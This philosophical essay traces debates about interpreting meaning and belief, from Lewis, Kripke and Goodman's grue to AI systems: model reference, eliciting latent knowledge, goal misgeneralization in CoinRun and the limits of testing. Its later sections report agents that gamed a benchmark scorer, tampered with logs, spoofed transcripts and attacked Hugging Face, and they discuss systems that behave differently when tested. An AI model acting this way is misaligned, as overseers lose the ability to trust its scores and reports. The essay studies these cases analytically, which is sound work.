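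Lewis also allows that a person could adopt a deviant meaning, which Shoemaker tried to rule out. She could decide to take up quaddition tomorrow to tease the philosophers, but she would have to say or think something that made the ordinary interpretation fit her badly. Mr. B does something similar when he finds fakes among red stones before t and then sends the green ones to the laboratory. If he does the same with metals and mushrooms, Lewis has no reason to deny that he projects "emeruby".

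Naturalness also changes the dispute between the two charitable interpreters who disagreed about what colour Um would be. Each read his own expectation into the stranger's word. On Lewis's view, the one who took "vell" to mean grue was wrong, because his habits of induction don't affect which property is more natural.

### Sentences nobody will ever use

Nearly all English sentences are too long for anyone to use, yet they seem to have meanings. This was a difficulty for Lewis's theory of how a population comes to speak a language. On that theory, members of the population conventionally avoid uttering a sentence unless it is true in the language, and they trust one another to do the same. But people never utter a million-word sentence, so they avoid uttering it falsely whatever it means. Two languages that agree about every sentence in use would therefore fit their conduct equally well,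 however much the languages differed about the rest.

The American philosopher Stephen Schiffer put this problem to Lewis, who first answered it by redefining trust as a ratio:

probability that someone utters the sentence, if it is true ÷ probability that someone utters it, if it is false

For "It's snowing" the ratio might be 100. For a very long sentence both probabilities are tiny, but the first could still be larger than the second. John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that people may give the utterance of such a sentence a probability of zero, which would leave the ratio undefined.

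Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, denies that very long sentences have zero probability of being uttered. He thinks anyone is less likely to utter a given million-word sentence than a given thousand-word one, which would make no sense if both probabilities were zero. But he gives up his appeal to trust for another reason. If you heard somebody produce a million words of clauses within clauses, you would suppose that he was trying to win a bet or delay a vote, and would hardly take it as a sign that the sentence was true. Whatever the sentence means, he would be about as likely to utter it if it were false as if it were true, so trust doesn't distinguish the languages.

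Lewis instead proposes what he calls the obvious solution. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences people use, these meanings fix the rules of grammar, and the rules fix the meanings of all other sentences. Lewis says that Kripke's sceptic had scared both him and Hawthorne away from this solution, because many sets of rules agree on the sentences in use. For example, one could add to English the rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great. Lewis calls such a grammar bent and the usual kind straight. Extrapolating means following straight rules, so bent ones don't count. But he can't define a straight rule as one that is short or simple to state in our language, because he has used straightness to explain what our language means.

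In a footnote he considers Schiffer's suggestion that the grammar in people's brains might be bent. He thinks the straight rules would still give the right meanings, because otherwise everyone who works out the meaning of an unused sentence would be speculating about neurology. This fits awkwardly with his treatment of Karl, whose dispositions were among the facts that settled what Karl meant. Anyone can say "cabbage" forty-one times in half a minute, and if a speaker's brain would lead her to take this as praise of God, then she has a disposition to understand it that way.

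### The bubble

J. Robert G. Williams, whose doctoral thesis examined rearrangements of reference, later devised another interpretation that fits everything an agent does. On this interpretation, the agent has beliefs only about a small region around her. In "Representational Scepticism: The Bubble Puzzle" (2016), he asks why we shouldn't interpret her this way.

On one deviant interpretation, the gemmologist believes that nothing exists outside a bubble around her. The bubble travels with her and contains everything that directly affects her senses or that she can directly move. Each world that she takes seriously on the ordinary interpretation has a bubble world that matches it inside the bubble throughout her life and contains nothing outside. We transfer her probabilities and values to the bubble worlds. She might post a letter to a friend in Colombia, 90% sure that it will arrive, although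 she will never hear whether it did. If its arrival is worth 10 to her and its loss nothing, posting it has an expected value of 9. The world where it arrives and the world where it is lost share one bubble world, in which the letter drops into the box and then ceases to exist. We give this bubble world the average of their values, weighted by her probabilities, which is also 9. The deviant interpretation therefore gives her just as good a reason to post the letter, although it says she doesn't believe in Colombia.

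Williams's answer relies on distinguishing structural from substantive rationality. Someone is structurally rational if her beliefs are consistent and her actions suit her beliefs and desires. To be substantively rational, she must also believe what her evidence supports and care about things worth caring about. The gemmologist is structurally rational on both interpretations. But her experience of maps, letters and imported stones gives her excellent reason to believe in Colombia and none to believe in a void, so she is more substantively rational on the ordinary interpretation. Williams holds that this is why the ordinary interpretation is correct.

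Naturalness doesn't obviously rule out the bubble interpretation. A bubble world contains stones with charge, mass and colour, like any other world, and "there is nothing further out" is a simple thought. The interpretation is faulty because it attributes to the gemmologist a belief that nobody with her evidence should hold. A defender of naturalness could reply that a moving boundary with no physical cause is a very unnatural thing to have beliefs about, but this seems a roundabout explanation of the fault.

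Some people have unreasonable beliefs, and Williams's principle must allow for them. If the gemmologist kept telling people that Colombia was a hoax and stopped buying stones from there, any interpretation on which she had ordinary beliefs about the country would fit her behaviour poorly.

### Shoemaker on properties and causal powers

In the late 1970s, Shoemaker returned to the difference between green and grue with a theory of what properties are. In "Causality and Properties" (1980), he held that a genuine property is one that contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. Being knife-shaped, for example, gives a thing the power to cut wood if the thing is also made of steel, but not if it is made of butter.

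Grue fails this test. A green emerald examined in 1990 and a blue one dug up in 2041 are both grue, but they affect light, cameras and eyes differently, and being grue gives them no power in common. On this theory, Mr. B's predicates don't stand for genuine properties.

The theory could also explain why people who learn a word from green samples come to mean green by it rather than grue. Every emerald the gemmologist learned from was both green and grue, but the stones affected her eyes because they were green, and would have affected them in the same way if nobody had examined them before. Lewis points out that any causal account of reference needs to distinguish among properties in some such way. He took naturalness as basic, whereas Shoemaker offers a way to explain it.

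The British philosopher Richard Swinburne objected to the theory in his reply to Shoemaker, *Properties, causation, and projectibility* (1980). He argued that our only grounds for saying that a thing has a causal power are the effects it typically produces. Every effect consists in something having a property. If that property were only a potential to contribute to further powers, we could recognise it only by its own effects, and those effects only by theirs, without end. Nobody would then be justified in attributing any property to anything.

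For instance, the gemmologist would know that an emerald is green from the light it reflects, and would know what kind of light it is from its effect on her eyes. Shoemaker could say that this chain of inferences ends with her experience, which she has without inferring anything. Swinburne could answer that she must then recognise her experience by what it is like rather than by what it does, so at least one property is more than a set of powers. His objection is a serious one to the claim that properties are nothing but powers, but it is much weaker against the claim that green makes a causal difference and grue doesn't, which is all an interpreter needs.

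### What makes naturalness bind meaning

Lewis had already used naturalness in his accounts of laws and causation when he applied it to meaning, in reply to Putnam. Putnam argues that any condition we lay down on what our words refer to is just more theory, and that someone can reinterpret its words along with the rest. Lewis answers that the condition holds independently of our laying it down. He thinks it obvious that our language has a fairly definite interpretation. Since our stipulations couldn't have produced it, something else must restrict what our words refer to, and he proposes the eligibility of the things referred to.

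This argument won't persuade Kripke's sceptic, who denies that our words have definite meanings. It also doesn't show why the restriction should be naturalness. In *Reference Magnetism*, Schwarz considers a word that has one meaning, although its use leaves several open. Someone could then know all the ordinary facts about use and causes without knowing what the word refers to. If we say it refers to the most natural candidate, a sceptic can ask why it doesn't refer to the least natural one, and we can't answer by appealing to use, because use fits both.

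Weatherson offers a better answer. On his reading, naturalness affects what words mean only because it affects what it is rational to believe. After seeing many green emeralds, the stranger has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not that all are grue. Saying that she believes they are all grue would attribute irrationality to her for no reason, and on Lewis's theory such attributions are false. If her sentence meant that all emeralds are grue, she could hardly think it was truthful to say it. A listener would also be foolish to take her word for it, knowing that she has never seen the stones that would have to be blue.

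Weatherson adds that the properties it is rational to project may not be the ones that matter to physics. Colours are easy to project but play little part in fundamental laws, while being an electron is highly natural but hard to project for anyone who doesn't know it is natural. The green and grue hypotheses describe whole worlds. Everything around us would share the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green, so sharing it doesn't make things alike in any important way. If the green hypothesis is easier to justify than the grue one, then, the reason must lie in what counts as good evidence.

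He also argues that everyone has to accept some distinction of this kind. If no property were better suited to projection than any other, past emeralds would support every prediction about the next one equally well, and nobody could learn anything from experience. This is a good argument, but it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because it doesn't explain why green is the property to project. Lewis and Weatherson have shown that someone with an answer to Goodman can use it against Kripke's sceptic.

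Philosophers have often credited Lewis with a simpler theory, on which a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Schwarz, in *Against magnetism*, finds no evidence that Lewis held it. He repeats in *Lewis on magnetism*, a later reply to Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride, that it was never Lewis's considered view. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride think the theory fills a gap, because Lewis's earlier work explained the truth conditions of whole sentences but not what single words refer to. But the 1983 paper supports something close to Weatherson's reading. After answering Putnam in terms of language, Lewis restates the problem for thought and brings in naturalness through charity.

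The simpler theory also has trouble with a case that Weatherson takes from Williams. Logicians can construct a mathematical model in which everything an ordinary speaker accepts is true, and her words may stand for very natural parts of it. Use and naturalness might then favour an interpretation on which "The beer is in the fridge" is about mathematics. Weatherson replies that a man who hears the sentence and wants a beer will walk to the fridge, and a belief about mathematics wouldn't explain why. Someone suggested to him that the walk might be a reply in an elaborate sign language. Weatherson answers that when the mayor announced a hurricane evacuation, he took his family, including an infant, out of Lower Manhattan, and he would not have gone to that trouble to make a remark about mathematics.

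How much naturalness matters may also vary from word to word. Sider (2014), in *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, suggests that scientists use words like "charge" for whatever real division in nature roughly fits their usage, even if this makes many of their earlier statements false. The meanings of "sofa" and "game" depend more on what people ordinarily say. "Green" seems more like "sofa". If naturalness counted for too much, "green" might mean some simple physical property that half of all green things lack.

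Some philosophers would do without naturalness. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis's theory of meaning could drop it without much damage. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to rebuild several of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties. Philosophers who take this approach would still need to explain why it is unreasonable to expect blue emeralds after seeing only green ones.

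### Strangers with other standards of similarity

Weatherson leaves open whether the properties that are rational to project are the same for every possible thinker. They might depend on how human beings generalise. If so, an interpreter who appealed to rationality would be judging a stranger by human habits, and might misread a stranger who generalised differently.

Suppose the stranger's eyes respond to ultraviolet light, and she uses "vell" only for green things that reflect it. Every emerald, lime and leaf the interpreter has watched her handle happens to reflect ultraviolet, so he wrongly translates "vell" as "green". The mistake comes from his short record, since she would not call a green thing "vell" if it absorbed ultraviolet. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter would know of this disposition and translate the word correctly. Naturalness would not prevent this, because her category is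 not grue-like.

A stranger who draws different conclusions from the same evidence is a harder case. Lewis's principle of charity requires that she and we learn by roughly the same method. He accepts that training can change a person's method, for example by teaching them to beware of hasty generalisation, and says that we shouldn't apply the principle too strictly. If she sends the wrong crystals to the laboratory year after year, an interpreter has to attribute to her either an unreasonable method or many unreasonable beliefs about forgers. Lewis tells him to weigh fit against charity but doesn't say how.

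If nothing she would ever do distinguishes the readings, as with the setting for Um, Lewis can look at others of her kind. In a 1983 postscript he says he had stated the problem of Karl too individualistically, and in the paper of the same year he interprets a subject's inner states partly by what those states do in other creatures of the same kind. If the brain state behind her order leads her fellows to bet on blue stones, that is some reason to think she expects a blue stone and wants a clash. A stranger who was the only one of her kind would have no fellows for comparison, and on Lewis's theory it would simply be true that she expected Um to be green.

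## What an artificial system's behaviour shows about what its outputs mean

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers in English can look up what the words mean in the public language, which Quine's linguist couldn't do with "gavagai". But the reader can't learn from a dictionary what the system itself represents, or whether it means anything by what it prints.

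Even when a person speaks, what the sentence means can differ from what the speaker has in mind. A boy who recites his school's Latin motto without understanding it utters a sentence with a definite meaning, but he doesn't have the thought it expresses. If a woman mistakes Beth for Anna and says "Anna is on the bridge", she has Beth in view, but her sentence is about Anna.

### Words with a history

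Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model has never had contact with anything but text. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anybody. Luke's message is about Peano, and it is false, because Gödel proved the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

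1. All that Luke has ever read about Peano is one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof.
2. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
3. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, and he has no experience or skill that would pick Peano out. His word refers to Peano because he took it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.
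4. A language model that learned from the same sentence took the word from the same people.
5. If the model thereby belongs to their linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Putnam's Twin Earth case supports step 3, and so does the case of a person who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "beech", we take her to be wrong, because she uses the word for whatever tree the experts call a beech.

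Mandelkern and Linzen think that the ordinary way chatbots converse is some evidence that models belong to our linguistic community, but they don't claim to have shown that they do. They also report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that models' words refer. Cappelen and Dever also appeal to facts outside the system, but they think the standard theories are too centred on humans to apply to it unchanged.

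The main objection, made by Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have them. Its strength depends on which intentions a speaker needs. Luke intends to talk about the man who proved incompleteness but ends up talking about someone else, so an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs can't be what gives a name its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as her community does. Small children presumably have this intention, although they couldn't describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

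The final example is an imagined man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. Most of us would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he types the name. The case shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It shows less about intentions, because Izzy has a human brain and we readily assume he is trying to talk as other people do.

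One can also accept that models lack these intentions and still hold that their outputs mean something. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's names get their reference from the intentions of the system's designers. Similarly, a bathroom scale intends nothing, but "70" on its display means 70 kilograms because its makers set it up to show weight. The paper denies the philosopher Steffen Koch's claim that a model's names connect to human chains of communication.

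Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even novel text from a model can take its meaning from the human writing it came from, as a photocopy does. They note that new names are harder to explain this way, because when a model coins a name for something, no earlier use connects the name to the thing. One solution is to say that the model has beliefs and intentions of its own, like a parent naming a baby.

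Most of this debate is about names and words like "beech". "Safe" is less clearly a word of that kind, but engineers have standards for it and other people defer to them. If a system's words inherit their public meaning, the output "this bridge is safe" is true only if the bridge is safe. A reader who knows nothing about the system can then call the output false when the bridge collapses. But he can't tell from the public meaning of "safe" what the system was responding to when it produced the word.

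### What a chatbot believes and wants

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism about the mind to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well, which is close to Davidson's and Lewis's approach to people. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* as a guide to how such ideas apply to chatbots.

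Wilder thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough for us to predict what it will do next from what it believes, wants and has been told. The predictions have to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational, since even a clock is predictable. He sees no way to avoid a normative standard of this kind, because bizarre enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour.

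He and his student Khurram Yamin have tried to make the standard exact for simple decisions. One of their conditions is that a belief should summarise all of an agent's information about what it doesn't know. Suppose a system puts the probability that a patient has flu at 70%. Once we know this figure, learning whether the patient has flu shouldn't help us predict whether the system recommends treatment. If it does help, the system is acting on information that its figure leaves out. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions, and concludes that they have beliefs, at least in tasks of this sort.

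It is less clear what has the beliefs in the case of a language model than in the case of the stranger who said "vell", who had one body and one life. A model can play a cautious accountant in one conversation and a reckless gambler in another. An interpreter could treat it as a single agent with inconsistent beliefs, or as a platform that produces many agents, each fairly consistent. Wilder leaves this question open. The choice affects how an interpreter weighs the evidence, because a contradiction between two conversations counts against the coherence of a single agent but not against the coherence of two separate ones.

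DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. A familiar example is a thermostat, whose behaviour we could explain by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. An interpretationist can answer that we don't need beliefs to explain a thermostat, since we can predict everything it does from a one-sentence description of its metal strip. We have no such description of a chatbot, but we might one day find one, and it would be odd if our finding it meant that the chatbot no longer had beliefs.

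Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask about internal representations as well as dispositions to act, so they can distinguish a system that has beliefs from one that only behaves as if it did. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to support that distinction, and that behaviour should come first.

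### A system that answers "safe"

Suppose a system uses readings from sensors inside bridges to label each bridge "safe" or "unsafe". A human reviewer checks its answers by looking at photographs of the bridges. All forty bridges he has checked were sound, and the system labelled every one "safe". Its answers fit the hypothesis that it uses "safe" for bridges that are safe just as well as the hypothesis that it uses the word for bridges that would look safe to the reviewer.

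The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, made this problem well known with *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021). The paper considers a model that predicts what cameras will show. A plan may produce a good picture by tampering with the cameras, and the model may contain the information that this has happened. Its users want a reporter, a component that answers their questions by drawing on the information in the model. The paper distinguishes a direct translator, a reporter that translates that information into answers, from a human simulator, which works out what a human observer would conclude from the picture.

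| Bridge | Condition | How it looks to the reviewer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forty checked so far | Sound | Sound | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| One with a wide crack in the deck | Dangerous | Dangerous | "Unsafe" | "Unsafe" |
| One with a cable corroded inside its casing | Dangerous | Sound | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |
| One with harmless rust stains | Sound | Dangerous | "Safe" | "Unsafe" |

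Adding cracked bridges to the training data doesn't help, because the reporters give the same answer about every bridge that the reviewer judges correctly. Adding the rust-stained bridge makes things worse, because if the reviewer labels it "unsafe", training penalises the direct translator for correctly reporting that it is safe.

"Would look safe to the reviewer" is like "grue" in that it has agreed with the ordinary word, "safe", in every case so far. But unlike "grue", it mentions no date, so waiting won't reveal the difference. It also isn't an odd predicate, because people have good reason to predict what their inspectors will think, and that reason is even stronger for a predictor trained on the inspectors' answers. Lewis could dismiss "grue" because it groups together things that have little in common. That reply is much weaker here, since training directly rewards a system for correctly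 predicting how things look to people.

Charity may even favour the deviant reading. Suppose an engineer opens the casing, finds the corrosion, and learns that the sensors had already recorded it when the system answered "safe". If "safe" means safe, the system was wrong despite having the evidence. If it means "would look safe to the reviewer", the system was right. The system may also represent the bridge as dangerous and answer "safe" to mislead. The answer is false in public English on all these readings, so knowing the public meaning doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

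Other behaviour can help. If the system also plans routes for heavy lorries and keeps them off the corroded bridge, it is acting on information that its answers leave out, which is the pattern Wilder's condition would detect. The engineer can also keep the sensor readings the same and tell the system that the next reviewer will open the casing. A direct translator has no reason to change its answer, while a human simulator that takes account of the new reviewer will switch to "unsafe". But if the answer stays the same, the system may still be simulating the old reviewer.

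He could retrain the system with better reviewers who open every casing. This would rule out the reading on which "safe" means "would look safe in photographs", but not the one on which "safe" means "would look safe to someone who opens the casing", and some metal fatigue is invisible even with the casing open. As with moving t to a later year, each improvement excludes some readings and leaves others. But the remaining readings are wrong about fewer bridges, which benefits the people who drive across them.

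Researchers have also looked for a training method that would penalise the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the idea that the model's internal state contains more detail than a human observer could infer. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations are consistent with what the observer sees, then uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one. Its answers vary as much as the proposal requires, but their details are made up.

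### One policy and many motives

In the bridge example, the interpreter had the answers to only some questions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that even an interpreter who knew what an agent would do in every situation couldn't tell from that alone what the agent wants. They discuss a machine trying to learn a person's preferences, but the result applies equally to a person studying a machine.

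A policy π represents an agent's behaviour by giving an action for each state the agent could be in. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and lapses. An explanation of the agent is a pair (p, R), which is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

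Any reward function whatever belongs to some compatible pair. One only has to combine it with a planner that produces π regardless of what the agent wants. Suppose that a commuter takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings, except when she is late. We would naturally say that she wants to stay dry and forgets things in a hurry. Her policy also has these explanations:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
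| --- | --- | --- |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action has reward 0 | She follows π whatever the reward function is |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does: R_π is 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing what she does: the action π prescribes has reward −1 and any other has 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
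| (−p, −R) | The opposite of what we thought, so she wants to get wet | She plans as badly as we thought she planned well |

The last pair also produces π because −p is defined as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. On this account, she takes her umbrella on cloudy mornings because she wants to get wet but is very bad at it, and she succeeds only when she is late.

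Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether the commuter wants to be dry or wet. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short extra program can turn any compatible pair (p, R) into π by applying p to R, so K(π) can exceed K(p, R) by at most a small constant. Another short program can build each of the first three pairs in the table from π, so these pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. And (−p, −R) needs only two more minus signs than (p, R), so those two pairs are almost equally simple.

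They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about this even when they agree about what she does. Even if the conjecture were false, the negated pair would remain as an alternative explanation.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, just as the simplicity of "green" depended on whether one started with "green" or "grue". One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations like negating a function or finding its maximum are short. It is hard to object to that restriction without already favouring a particular pair.

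The result goes beyond the one Lewis found when he exchanged the probabilities and values of possible worlds. Lewis still assumed that the agent acts sensibly on her beliefs and desires, but here that assumption is also in question. Armstrong and Mindermann propose a similar remedy. They say that an observer needs normative assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that he can't learn these from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions. If a grandmaster blunders in a match for the world title, people assume that he made a mistake, but if he blunders against his six-year-old daughter, they wonder whether he did it on purpose.

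We make these assumptions about each other with some confidence because we are alike, but we have much less reason to make them about a machine. When the system answers "safe" for the corroded bridge, we can suppose either that it wants to tell the truth but is bad at it, or that it wants approval and gives the answers that win it.

### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with a simple video game shows this ambiguity. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Their behaviour in training fitted both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

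*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a later version. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way, so collecting it doesn't establish that the agent was after it. The researchers think the trained agent's 3.63 percentage point lead may be only because it was better at not dying. When it missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

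The percentage alone would have misled an interpreter, who also needed to know how often an agent that wasn't seeking the coin would get it anyway, and what the agent being interpreted did after missing it.

Training on more varied levels changes the result. In the original experiment, agents ran past the coin less often when it had appeared in random places more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and also trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. That agent then found coins placed anywhere. It didn't learn a stranger goal that was equally consistent with its training, such as getting the coin if it is in the last fifth and otherwise running to the end.

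The agents generalised from a limited set of examples, and they didn't pick a goal at random from all those that fitted. They learned "get to the end", which worked as well in training as "get the coin" and was presumably easier to learn. These were small agents that played one game, so they are weak evidence about how often a modern chatbot learns the wrong goal. But they show that the ordinary interpretation of a system's training can be false while a simple alternative is true.

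### What a finite number of tests can exclude

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he claims to have proved that we can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until after it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create an illusion that the problem is solved. His argument has the same form as Goodman's. Developers can observe a system in only finitely many situations, and some functions that fit all these observations produce good behaviour in every test and disastrous behaviour afterwards.

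The premises are true, but they apply to everything. If a lift has always stopped at the right floor, infinitely many functions fit its record, including some on which it falls to the basement next week. We still rely on lift inspections. A system isn't likely to have learned a deviant function just because that function fits the data. The agent that found coins throughout the level could have learned any of infinitely many bad goals, but it learned a good one.

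Testing can also support a claim about how often a system fails. A system that fails once in a thousand cases has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests. If a system passes them all, we have good reason to think that its failure rate is lower than one in a thousand. We can't be certain of this, but Arvan's proof is an objection only to claims of certainty.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the cases in which people will use the system, and Arvan's argument against this assumption is better than his general one. A system that could tell a test from ordinary use, as a lift can't, could pass any number of tests and behave differently afterwards, and no amount of random sampling from the tests would reveal this. His case is strongest when somebody can describe a particular deviant function, such as "would look safe to the reviewer", and explain why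 training might produce it.

On the other hand, an interpreter can do things with an artificial system that Mr. A could never do with Mr. B. Mr. A had to wait until t, but a researcher can tell a chatbot this afternoon that it is 2041 and show it a new emerald. She can also copy the system, give one copy a record in which red stones were often glass and the other a record in which green ones were, and see which stones each would send to the laboratory. If an answer surprises her, she can run the same system a thousand times from the same starting point to check whether it was a slip. Researchers have trained language models to behave one way when the prompt gives one year and another way when it gives a later one, and changing the year in the prompt reveals the difference.

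Such experiments depend on the system's taking the situation at face value. A person who is told that it is 2041 can look around for evidence, and a chatbot may also find signs that the date is false. It may then answer as it would in a test about 2041, not as it would in 2041. Some systems can attend closely to how people test them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, spent several days working together to trick the program that was scoring them. This doesn't show that the agents could have recognised a disguised test, but an interpreter can no longer assume that testing a system doesn't affect how it behaves.

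### What OpenAI's agents wanted

The agents' efforts were part of an incident in which they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August 2026 with help from Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer for ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

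The investigators had an unusually full record, which included more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised board, and transcripts of what individual agents had done. The order of events also supports METR's reading. Greenblatt says that the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and even attempted to tamper with logs. The agents already had a way to produce answers but didn't know whether the scorer would accept them, so they had an obvious use for information about the scorer.

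The investigators interpret the agents in the way Davidson and Lewis describe, by attributing a desire that makes sense of the agents' words and actions, given what the agents could have known. The attribution is reasonable and rules out some rivals. For example, it would be perverse to say that the agents wanted to fail the test and were bad at failing, although Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair would fit everything the agents did.

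Other readings are harder to dismiss. People seldom want to understand a marking scheme for its own sake. The agents would have had reason to study the scorer if they wanted a high score, or if they thought finding a way round it was part of the exercise. They may have tried to tamper with logs to hide what they were doing, or only because the scorer relied on logs. These differences matter for predicting what such agents would do in a task with no scorer.

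A motive that fits the group may not fit every member. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some may have had the aim that METR describes, while others simply followed the messages on the board. At least one agent refused, and a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes its reasons. The agent suspected that another had uploaded malicious datasets and "might be trying to access hidden trajectories", which it called malicious. It was also guessing at another agent's motive from behaviour, and its guess differed slightly from METR's.

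noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, meaning they gave a false picture of what had happened, so an investigator can't treat a transcript as a plain record of an agent's reasons. Even a genuine transcript needs interpretation, since an agent that writes "we need to understand the scorer" may be stating its aim or writing what the other agents on the board would expect to read. Some readers also criticised OpenAI's terms of access for the investigators as too restrictive for an independent inquiry.

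Reruns could distinguish between some of these readings. Researchers could put copies of the agents in a sealed environment where the answers are easy to find and the scorer is hard to inspect, and see which the agents pursue. They could also tell the agents that nobody will record a score. If the agents then stopped inspecting the scorer, this would suggest they had studied it for the sake of the score, provided they believed what they were told.

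## What inspecting a system's internal workings adds

An investigator who distrusts a transcript can also examine what happened inside the system while it was writing. A language model is a neural network, a program that turns its input into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers, the weights, stay fixed after training, while others, the activations, change with every input. Researchers with access to a model can read any of these numbers and alter them to see what happens, whereas Mr. A could do nothing like this to Mr. B.

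Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "propositional interpretability" to mean interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals. He distinguishes this from finding out which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers must also identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal. His long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

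This is Lewis's problem about Karl, except that the interpreter starts from the facts about a computation and its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could know as much about Karl as his problem supposes, but Chalmers thinks researchers can come close with an artificial system. Chalmers also avoids the dispute about whether such systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

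An interpreter who has a complete list of the numbers in a network still needs a theory of content to work out what any of them represents. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, as a detector in the eye represents edges because it fires when there are edges. The second is that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. He thinks the first works less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that the second often leaves several interpretations open.

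Both difficulties affect methods that researchers already use. In one experiment that Chalmers reviews, researchers found activations that were crucial for a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained that part of the network to produce "Rome". The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it is doubtful that the retraining gave it a new belief about where the tower is. In another experiment, researchers amplified a feature that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept talking about the bridge. But other bridges can activate the feature too, much as cows on a dark night can prompt Boghossian's speaker to say "horse".

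### A network that adds on dials

Addition is a cleaner test, because everybody knows the right answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo a prime number, usually 113. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 68 + 57 is 12. The main network was trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

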